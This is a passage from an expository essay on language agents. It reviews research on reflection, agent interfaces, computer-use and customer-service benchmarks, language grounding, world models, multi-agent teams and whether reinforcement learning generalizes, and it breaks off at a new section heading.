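On these figures, self-criticism lowered the agent's score when there were no test results to base it on, and test results didn't raise the score unless the agent also explained them. This fits the idea that reasoning and acting make up for each other's weaknesses, but each 8-point difference is only four problems and could be due to chance.

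The feedback from an action can also mislead an agent. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%. The agent submitted programs that passed tests it had written itself, and about 16% of those programs were wrong. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, about 1% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the score rose from 80% to 91%.

With Reflexion, an agent in the WebShop online shop showed no sign of improving after four attempts at 100 shopping requests, and its notes were of little use. Shinn and colleagues think the task required more varied searches than the agent could come up with. Reflexion also did not improve the results of StarChat, a weaker model, on HumanEval. Learning this way requires a model that can work out why it failed, and the lesson is lost when the note is gone.

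### How the interface changes the result

What an agent learns from an action depends partly on how the harness presents the result. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) showed this by testing GPT-4 Turbo in different setups on 300 real software faults. In the simplest, a search program selected files that seemed relevant and the model wrote a fix without taking any actions. In another, the model worked through an ordinary Linux terminal. The SWE-agent system kept the terminal but added commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

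| Version | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| No actions | 2.7% |
| Ordinary terminal | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editing command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent without automatic rejection of faulty edits | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent showing 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| SWE-agent without its search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent showing search results one by one | 12.0% |

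Being able to act raised the success rate from 2.7% to 11.0%, and a better interface raised it to 18.0% with the same model. The editing command mattered most. In an ordinary terminal, changing a file often produces no output, so the agent can't see whether the change worked. SWE-agent's command replaces the chosen lines, displays the new version and rejects edits that break the rules of the programming language. Catching mistakes early matters because agents recover from them poorly. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failed attempt.

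The one-by-one search imitated the search function in code editors. It did worse than having no search commands, because the agent kept opening every match until it ran out of money or space in its context. A person would skim the results and skip most of them. An interface that suits people can therefore work badly for an agent. With 300 faults, a difference of one or two points means little, but the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

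*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls on developers to redesign software so that agents can operate it directly, and treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a temporary fix. Such a redesign might make agents more useful without making their models more capable. It also would not help agents use the many existing programs designed only for people.

### Computer use on short and long tasks

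An agent that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard could, in principle, work with almost any program. Yao co-wrote the papers on ReAct, InterCode, Reflexion and SWE-agent, so other groups' tests of computer use are also a useful check on claims about the benefits of acting. Two of the best known are WebArena, which uses copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, and OSWorld, which uses real desktop programs. Zhu and Cai collect the early scores, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) adds recent ones. The scores in this table count only fully completed tasks.

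| Test | System | Tasks completed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Best GPT-4 agent in the original study | 14.4% | 78.2% |
| WebArena | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (2025) | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| OSWorld | Best agent in the original study | Below 12.2% | 72.4% |
| OSWorld | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (2025) | 38.1% | 72.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified, a revised version | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 83.5% | Not given |
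| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 20.6% | Not given |

Scores on OSWorld have risen greatly, even allowing for the test's revision. But its tasks took people a median of about two minutes and rarely involved more than one or two programs. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and many require the agent to combine information from several programs.

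One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent follows a PDF tutorial, finds the right amount in messy receipts, traces the order through email and a bank account, and gets employee details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, ask about it, and check the claim before submitting it.

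OSWorld 2.0 also awards partial scores based on checkpoints, which average 27 per task. Opus 4.8 earned a partial score of 54.8%, which can include credit for tasks it failed. An agent that fills in most of the expense claim but submits the wrong amount, for example, earns partial credit without producing a usable claim. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all of them in only about 25% of tasks (0.95²⁷). On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

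Agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They seldom had trouble with basic control of the computer. They spent less than 7% of their steps and other effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes, and often didn't check the environment, where they could have seen that something was wrong.

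Agents can still fail because they don't click precisely enough, especially on other kinds of device. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could identify the right part of the screen and still fail because its position was slightly off.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 also depend on which actions the harness allows. The main official results mostly come from agents that use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can also run terminal commands on the same machine, so a higher score from it wouldn't necessarily mean its model was better at using a screen. In that system, qwen3.7-plus acts as the agent, plays the user and makes the judgements that ordinary code can't. Those judgements account for only about 12% of the total score, but the model may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

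### Whether text alone can carry meaning

Acting is also relevant to an older dispute about whether a language model can know what words mean. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between language and something outside it, particularly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written text, cannot learn this relation.

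"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no idea what to suggest.

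A current language model could give sensible advice about the bear, because its training text contains a lot about bears. This weakens the example as a prediction of what models can do. But Bender and Koller's claim is about understanding, so they could reply that the model is only repeating what others wrote.

Su once held a similar view but now favours what he calls the "textual twin" theory. A model may learn from text that an apple is a round fruit with red, green or yellow skin, and that red is a colour in the visible spectrum. The words in those descriptions are in turn linked to other words. If the resulting network has much the same structure as the physical world, Su argues, it may fix the meaning of "apple" without the model ever seeing one. He still thinks experience of the physical world could make learning far more efficient, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

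The theory works only if the network of relations between words is rich enough that just one set of things fits it. If every relation also held between some other set of things, a reader couldn't tell from the text which set the words were about. Su's idea is plausible for a word as well connected as "apple", but he offers it as a theory and doesn't report a test of it.

*Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman, Jesse Thomason and colleagues, argues that learning language fully requires perception, physical action and contact with other people as well as text.

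Actions do seem to close the gap in some environments. Su notes that when a user asks the sleep assistant for data, a database query can capture most of what the user intends. The agent can run the query and see whether "sleep time" refers to hours in bed or hours asleep. The database's reply is still text, as Bender and Koller might object, but it depends on what is in the database and on what the agent did, whereas their octopus only overhears messages. The gap is harder to close for a word like "apple", because no database query can return an apple's taste.

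The kitchen robot SayCan shows how a physical agent can combine knowledge from text with experience. Its language model estimates how useful a skill would be for the instruction, and a separate network, trained on robot experience, estimates whether the skill would succeed in the robot's current situation. The robot chooses the skill with the highest product of the two:

P(useful | instruction) × P(succeeds | situation)

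Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives a vacuum cleaner a score of 0.5 and a sponge 0.3 (these figures are invented). If there is no vacuum cleaner in the room, its chance of success is 0, while the sponge's might be 0.9. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot fetches the sponge. In tests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. Adding the estimates of success nearly halved the planning errors. Su points out that SayCan needed a complete list of possible actions at every step, which a robot in an unfamiliar home might not have.

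### Learning with less human language

Some researchers agree that AI has to learn from the world but doubt that human language should be at its centre. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes an agent built around a world model that predicts the results of its actions. He argues that people and animals get most of their common sense by watching the physical world and interacting with it. His agent would compare the predicted results of several plans and choose the best, without needing language. It would predict an abstract summary of the next state instead of every pixel, since details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are often unpredictable and don't matter.

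V-JEPA 2, a Meta system based on this idea, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of video of robots. The user gives the robot a picture of the desired result. If s summarises the robot's current view and g summarises the goal picture, the system looks for actions a₁, …, aₙ that minimise

distance(P(s, a₁, …, aₙ), g)

where P is the model's prediction of what the robot will see after those actions. The robot takes the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. Zhu and Cai report that this worked on robot arms in two laboratories without further training there. This is good evidence that an agent can plan and act without words. However, the tests covered only simple handling of objects, and as Zhu and Cai point out, they did not involve lasting goals, varied equipment or open human environments.

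An agent can use both language and a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* treats predicting the environment as a missing part of language agents, and a person might give LeCun's agent its goal in words. The disagreement is mainly about which of the two should do most of the reasoning.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, objects to training AI to imitate human text. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view, pretraining gives the model no goal in the world and no feedback from the world when it is wrong. He thinks agents should learn from the consequences of their actions.

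This objection is stronger against pretraining alone than against a language agent that also learns from its actions. Yao's answer is that trial and error takes far too long without the priors that pretraining supplies. CALM and Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment both support this, but neither shows that the priors have to come from human text. LeCun would take them from video, and animals learn without text or video.

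Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, take a less sweeping view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that human data produced broadly capable systems but expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Such agents would act over long periods and pursue rewards from the environment, such as a change in a user's heart rate or sleep, rather than from a person's opinion of their answers.

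Silver and Sutton also think that agents may eventually find better ways to reason than in human language. They argue that a system trained to imitate human thought may inherit its errors. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond these ideas, either system would have had to make predictions, act and see what happened. If Silver and Sutton are right, acting is essential to more general AI, and reasoning in human language is useful but may be temporary.

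An ordinary language agent has to write its calculator commands as text. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model extra outputs that were not words. One opened the calculator, and the model could then choose only the calculator's buttons until it pressed "=" and returned to writing text. They set each new output's starting probability close to that of the word describing it, so the model still benefited from pretraining. During training, they sometimes made the model open the calculator at a plausible moment and compared the result with what it would otherwise have achieved.

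The next table compares the new system with the best text-command version on each task, for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an equation that gives a target value.

| Task | 3B, text commands | 3B, new actions | 7B, text commands | 7B, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 49.2% | 75.2% | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| Arithmetic | 70.8% | 69.2% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
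| Word problems with large numbers | 46.8% | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.7% |
| Counting digits | 94.8% | 93.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The new actions helped a great deal in Countdown, where each result affects what to try next, but not in plain arithmetic, where the calculation is fixed from the start. The training method explains only part of the gain. In a separate Countdown comparison with the same standard training for both, the new actions scored 75.1% and text commands 58.2%.

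When the 3-billion-parameter model acted without words in Countdown, it wrote about 20 planning phrases per run, such as a remark that it was far from the target. The versions with text commands wrote two or three. Yue and colleagues think that learning to control a tool through text had interfered with the model's use of language for reasoning.

In another task, the model had to sort hidden numbers by comparing and swapping them. It learned to sort four numbers perfectly after about 70 training steps. AlphaDev, a reinforcement-learning system that discovered sorting methods without a language model, took about a million, although it had the harder job of writing low-level machine instructions. The sorting model began with knowledge from human text, planned in ordinary language and took actions that weren't words. The experiment therefore supports separating action from language, but it doesn't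 test Silver and Sutton's prediction that agents will find something better than language to think in.

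## Communicating with people and with other agents

An agent that reasons and acts well can still do the wrong thing, because some of the information it needs isn't in its environment. The sleep assistant can look up what each column of the database records, but only the user knows whether they meant hours in bed or hours asleep. Communication gives an agent access to the knowledge and goals of people and other agents, which makes it a separate part of the argument for more general AI.

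Language lets anyone give an agent a new task without programming, and lets the agent ask questions, report results and accept corrections. It also lets agents divide up work, criticise each other's results and pass on what they have learned. These uses do not depend on whether human language evolved mainly for thought or for communication.

### Instructions in ordinary words

In *Language agents*, Su calls conversation the main reason for ChatGPT's success. He thinks ChatGPT's core abilities were probably little better than those of earlier models, but people could now use them by typing ordinary sentences. Agents also benefit, because a single sentence may be enough to give them a new task that would once have required new rules or more training.

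A sentence leaves a lot unsaid, though, and a misunderstanding matters more once the agent can act. Su imagines an agent that mishears a colleague's name, Sara, as Satya and sends a meeting invitation to the company's chief executive. One precaution, used by a conversational assistant in Microsoft Outlook, is to ask users to confirm any action with effects outside the conversation. Su warns that too many such questions become a burden, and he knew of no good general way to balance that burden against the risk of mistakes.

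Most tests of agents don't measure how well they communicate with people. In *The Second Half*, Yao complains that an agent under test typically receives a task, works alone and gets a score. He points out that nobody deals with customer service by sending one enormous message, waiting ten minutes and expecting the reply to settle everything. His complaint applies to the household games and software bugs that researchers used to test ReAct and SWE-agent.

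### A simulated customer and a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks that involve a simulated customer. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It can talk to the customer and look up or change records, and it must follow a written policy. GPT-4 plays the customer, using an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each option would save. Her instruction also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief.

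The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and tells her the two figures, 54.04 and 41.64. A program checks this by comparing the final database with the one correct result and searching the agent's messages for the figures, so the wording of the conversation can vary. The check misses some violations, such as processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

GPT-4o did best, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the policy from its prompt, its score fell by only 4.4 points on the shop tasks, where common sense was usually enough. On the airline tasks, which had complicated rules about baggage and cancellations, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Putting unfamiliar rules in the prompt could thus change what the model did without any training. The weaker GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points without the airline policy,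 probably because it could hardly follow the policy in the first place.

Some failures happened because the agent asked too few questions. One customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items", and GPT-4o exchanged the first before finding out about the second. The policy did not allow another exchange after that.

### Success once and success every time

A company that handles thousands of requests needs an agent that succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task several times and measured pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

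C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, with six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it succeeds four times in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and eight times in a row 17%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o, which had a 61.2% success rate in the shop, would succeed eight times in a row about 2% of the time, but the published figure was just under 25%.

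The difference arises because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always succeeded at 61.2% of the tasks and always failed at the rest would have a pass^8 of 61.2%. In general, if a is the average success rate on one attempt,

aᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ a

with the lower limit applying when all tasks are equally hard. GPT-4o's result lies between the two limits, so there must have been many tasks that it sometimes completed and sometimes didn't. The request and the database were the same each time, and only the course of the conversation varied.

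### When the customer has to help

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds technical support for phones, where the agent controls the company's records and the customer controls the phone. To fix a connection, the agent may have to persuade the customer to check the status bar and turn off airplane mode.

GPT-4.1 succeeded at 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the customer and let the agent also control the phone, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with the customer. However, the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as a solution, which may explain part of the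 difference.

Newer agents do much better. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the phone tasks. All 30 scores on the page came from the developers themselves, and the site had verified none of them. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* gives results for a corrected version of the airline test, which keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks and leaves out those with faults such as wrong answers or answers that broke the airline's policy. Low scores on the original test were therefore partly due to faulty tasks.

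The last column of this table gives the lower limit, a⁴, for each agent. The true figure for four successes in a row lies between the two columns.

| Test and agent | One attempt | Four in a row, if all tasks are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2% | 14% |
| Phone support, GPT-4.1 (2025) | 34% | 1% |
| Corrected airline test, highest score listed (2026) | 83.1% | 48% |
| Phone support, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 99.3% | 97% |

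If the self-reported phone score is accurate, repeated success on that test is no longer rare. The airline result allows for much more inconsistency. Princeton HAL also rates how consistent each agent's outcomes are, but a high rating doesn't necessarily mean an agent is good. One agent with 32.1% accuracy was rated 0.69, higher than the 0.50 given to an agent with 78.5% accuracy, presumably because the weaker agent failed the same tasks each time.

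### Simulated customers and real ones

The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. They found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone conversations. The phone's limited functions left less room for error. The errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively.

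Such errors greatly lower scores that require repeated success. If the customer randomly ruined 12% of conversations, a perfect agent would succeed on 88% of single attempts but would succeed four times in a row only 60% of the time.

People may also behave differently from a model that plays the customer correctly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated users on τ-bench's 165 tasks and found that they behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human users in tests of agents. A high score with simulated customers is therefore good evidence that an agent can follow a policy through a conversation, but weaker evidence that it can cope with real customers.

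### Negotiation and planning in Cicero

A customer usually wants the agent to succeed, whereas people in a negotiation have conflicting aims. Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, negotiated in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of Europe, talking in private and then revealing their moves simultaneously. Players need allies but can't fully trust them, because nobody has to keep a promise.

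Cicero had a language model for conversation and a separate planner for strategy. The planner used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do. It then looked for moves that were valuable but not too unlike those of a human player, because a plan that assumes perfectly calculating opponents can fail against people. In simplified form, it chose a policy π that maximised

expected value − λ D(π ‖ h)

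where h is a model of how humans play, D measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets how much that departure counts. The resulting probability of a move a is proportional to h(a) · e^(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the move's value.

In a hypothetical example, a human would attack 90% of the time and retreat 10% of the time, but retreating is worth 0.2 more. With λ = 0.1, the planner raises the probability of retreating to about 45%. With λ = 1, it raises it to only 12%.

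The developers linked Cicero's messages to its moves through "intents", which were the moves Cicero planned to make and those it was trying to get the recipient to make. They estimated the intents behind each message in tens of thousands of human games and trained the language model to write messages that fitted them. During play, the planner supplied the intents, the model wrote a message, and filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or contradicted the plan. Each reply could change the planner's predictions, and therefore Cicero's moves and its next message.

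Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This shows that a system can connect negotiation to planning well enough to compete with people. But much of the success may be due to Cicero's planner, which worked only for Diplomacy. Cicero also didn't reason in words, so it wasn't a language agent by Yao's definition. And although its messages were linked to its moves, it could still break a promise, because its plan could change after it had sent a message.

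### Dividing work among specialised agents

Several language agents can also work on one task. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe teams in which a manager assigns the work, workers do it and a critic checks it. The agents may share a memory or debate their answers.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple team in which a manager could send work to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. The workers reported only to the manager. The team used Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. The next table compares it with two single agents that used the tools directly. In all three systems, the model in charge could reason before acting.

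| Test | One agent, 8B | Team, 8B | One agent, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, questions that require tools | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA, expert-level science | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue, questions that require several facts | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |

The team of small models roughly matched a single model four times the size, and did better at mathematics. Its success depended on the manager's reasoning. When no model could reason first, the team scored 12.7% on GAIA, while a single small agent scored 15.2%. With a reasoning manager, replacing the 8-billion-parameter workers with 1.7-billion-parameter ones made no difference to the GAIA score.

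The team's advantage didn't come from using more text, since it used at most 11,700 tokens per question and a single small agent that reasoned used about 19,500. The single agent reread all its earlier tool results at every step, while the team's manager read a compact summary. The summary may therefore have contributed more to the advantage than the division of labour did. Żywot and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the same kind of summary, so their experiment can't show whether it did.

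### Comparing teams with single agents fairly

Many comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent let the team do more reasoning. Five agents that each write 1,000 tokens of reasoning use five times the budget of one agent that writes 1,000. Extra reasoning often improves answers by itself. For example, PaLM-540B did better on HotpotQA when its answer was chosen by a vote among 21 attempts. To find out whether organising agents into a team helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same total budget.

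Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this for questions that require several linked facts. They tested four models and five kinds of team, limiting the total number of thinking tokens, which a system uses to reason before it answers. This table gives the average share of correct answers across the models and two sets of questions.

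| Total thinking tokens | One agent | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, although three of the teams had almost caught up by 10,000. Comparing systems with different token budgets can mislead. A debate with 2,000 tokens did better than a single agent with 500, which averaged 39.0%, but worse than a single agent with 2,000.

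Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M a message that one agent writes to another on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something useful from C but can't add anything about the answer. Whatever a second agent could conclude from the message, the first could in principle conclude by writing the same message to itself.

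The theorem compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real models don't use their contexts perfectly. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the context with random tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, but the team working in sequence did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. Teams may therefore help most when a single agent has trouble telling useful information from misleading information. This could also partly explain why the small team succeeded with web pages and files.

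The agents in the experiment had no tools. If a worker can search the web, its message can contain facts that were never in the manager's context, so the theorem is no longer a reason to prefer the manager working alone. A single agent could run the same search, but a team can run several searches at once and finish sooner. Giving both the same thinking budget is the fair way to test whether teamwork improves reasoning, but a user with a deadline may reasonably care more about time.

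Teams can also make mistakes that a single agent avoids. In Tran and Kiela's tests, agents working in sequence considered more people, places and other possible answers than a single agent. This sometimes led them to a correct answer that the single agent missed, but more often they drifted from the question and got it wrong when the single agent got it right. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that debates can also drift from the original problem as they get longer. Debate was the most consistently strong kind of team in Tran and Kiela's experiment, but their debaters criticised each other only once.

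### Passing on what an agent has learned

The argument for teams is stronger when no single agent could have all the relevant experience. Yao observes that a software engineer gets better at fixing a large program as she becomes familiar with it, while a coding agent can fix many faults in the same program without becoming any more familiar with it. Written notes could help, since Reflexion's notes already improve an agent's next attempt at the same task, and another agent could read them too.

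Su expects agents that communicate to form much more advanced systems. They could in principle pass on knowledge faster than people do, because software can copy a note to thousands of agents at once. A note in words can also pass between different models, which generally can't exchange weights. The note may leave out much of what its writer knew, but it still helps a reader who would otherwise know nothing about the subject, so Tran and Kiela's theorem is not an objection here.

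Agents built by different developers also need a common way to exchange work. Zhu and Cai describe Agent2Agent, an open protocol that defines how agents hand tasks to one another without seeing how the other works. They add that such protocols make agents easier to connect but don't establish that one agent can trust another with a task.

The team experiments don't show that knowledge builds up as it passes between agents, as it has in human societies, because the teams shared information within one task and then started again. Mistakes spread as easily as useful lessons, and a reader may have no way to check a confident but mistaken note. Zhu and Cai also warn that agents in a team can fail together. If five independent critics each overlooked an error 20% of the time, all five would overlook it only 0.03% of the time. If they were copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could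 overlook it as much as 20% of the time.

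## Whether these skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks

Yao writes in *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes" once an agent has language pretraining and can reason. How much this means depends on how different the new tasks are from the ones the agent trained on, such as answering questions about one user's sleep.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The instance | Another user's records in the same database |
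| The tools | The same records, available only through a phone app |
| The kind of environment | A fault in a piece of software |
| The goal | An unfamiliar program with no instructions, where the agent has to work out what counts as success |

Success further down the table is stronger evidence of generality. The ALFWorld games were only new instances of familiar kinds of task, and even there, prompted agents nearly always failed if the examples in their prompts came from a different kind of task.

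### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI once hoped that agents trained on a wide variety of tasks would learn skills that transfer to new ones. In 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs that an agent operated through the screen, keyboard and mouse. World of Bits, a related project with Stanford, focused on tasks in a web browser. According to Yao, the plan was to turn every digital world into an environment and solve it with reinforcement learning, which would amount to general AI for anything on a computer.

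OpenAI used reinforcement learning to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao attributes this to a lack of priors, the knowledge an agent has before it starts learning a task. Without them, an agent that learns to press "Submit" on one site has no basis for expecting "Send" to do the same job on another. A pretrained language model has this knowledge from its training text, although CALM showed that it was not enough when the part that chose the actions was trained from scratch.

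### Training in one environment and testing in another

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate correct answers. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with left and right. In a version with street images, it trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities.

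| Changed condition | Before this training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Left and right instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Imitation made the model worse under all three changes, presumably because it had learned to reproduce the old answers. Reinforcement learning helped under all three, though only slightly with the cards. Before reinforcement learning, the model needed a round of imitation so that it would give its answers in a usable form. The new instances changed a rule or the scenery but kept the same goal.

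*SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, tested whether skills carry over between less similar tasks. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it play Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker with a three-card deck, against itself. Its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, more than when it imitated 25,000 expert games. The researchers attributed the gain to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

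Another experiment makes this harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues rewarded an older Qwen model at random while it practised mathematics. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models gained little from random rewards. Some of the benefit of training on poker may therefore have come from mathematical ability that the Qwen model already had and that almost any such training would bring out.

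Transfer can also fail between tasks that look similar. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, a 2025 position paper, describes simple problems, such as sorting, that language models easily solved in Python and Java. The best models of the time struggled when they had to solve the same problems in an obscure programming language with a different syntax. Only the language had changed, so much of their apparent skill at sorting must have depended on having seen it in familiar code.

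### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a more basic question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They wanted to know whether a model can solve anything after reinforcement learning that it couldn't solve before. They let each model attempt a problem many times and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is

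pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This is much easier to satisfy than τ-bench's pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given only a few attempts. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. Yue, Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more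 likely to use solutions they could already find, and that it narrowed the range of solutions they tried. This fits Hanna and Corrado's proof that an agent learns to think only where thinking leads to a better sub-policy that it already has.

Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model, the trained model stayed ahead of the original however many attempts were allowed. Yue, Chen and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems.

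Other researchers have replied that the fault lies in the training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems of several kinds. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt, including one kind that was not in its training. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and smaller in mathematics, which it already did fairly well.

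In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025) used made-up functions on strings of letters so that pretraining couldn't have supplied the skill being tested. They first taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two. The model could then solve longer combinations than any it had practised, and its skill at combining carried over to another task whose basic operations it already knew. Training a model to imitate worked solutions did not have this effect.

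The two sides may be describing different situations. A short period of reinforcement learning on familiar problems seems mainly to improve reliability, whereas longer training on problems that combine old skills in new ways can produce new abilities. Reliability matters a great deal to an agent's user, because an action such as cancelling a flight can't be tried many times and only the best attempt kept. But most of this evidence comes from problems stated in full at the start, so the model didn't have to discover anything by acting.

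### Games without instructions

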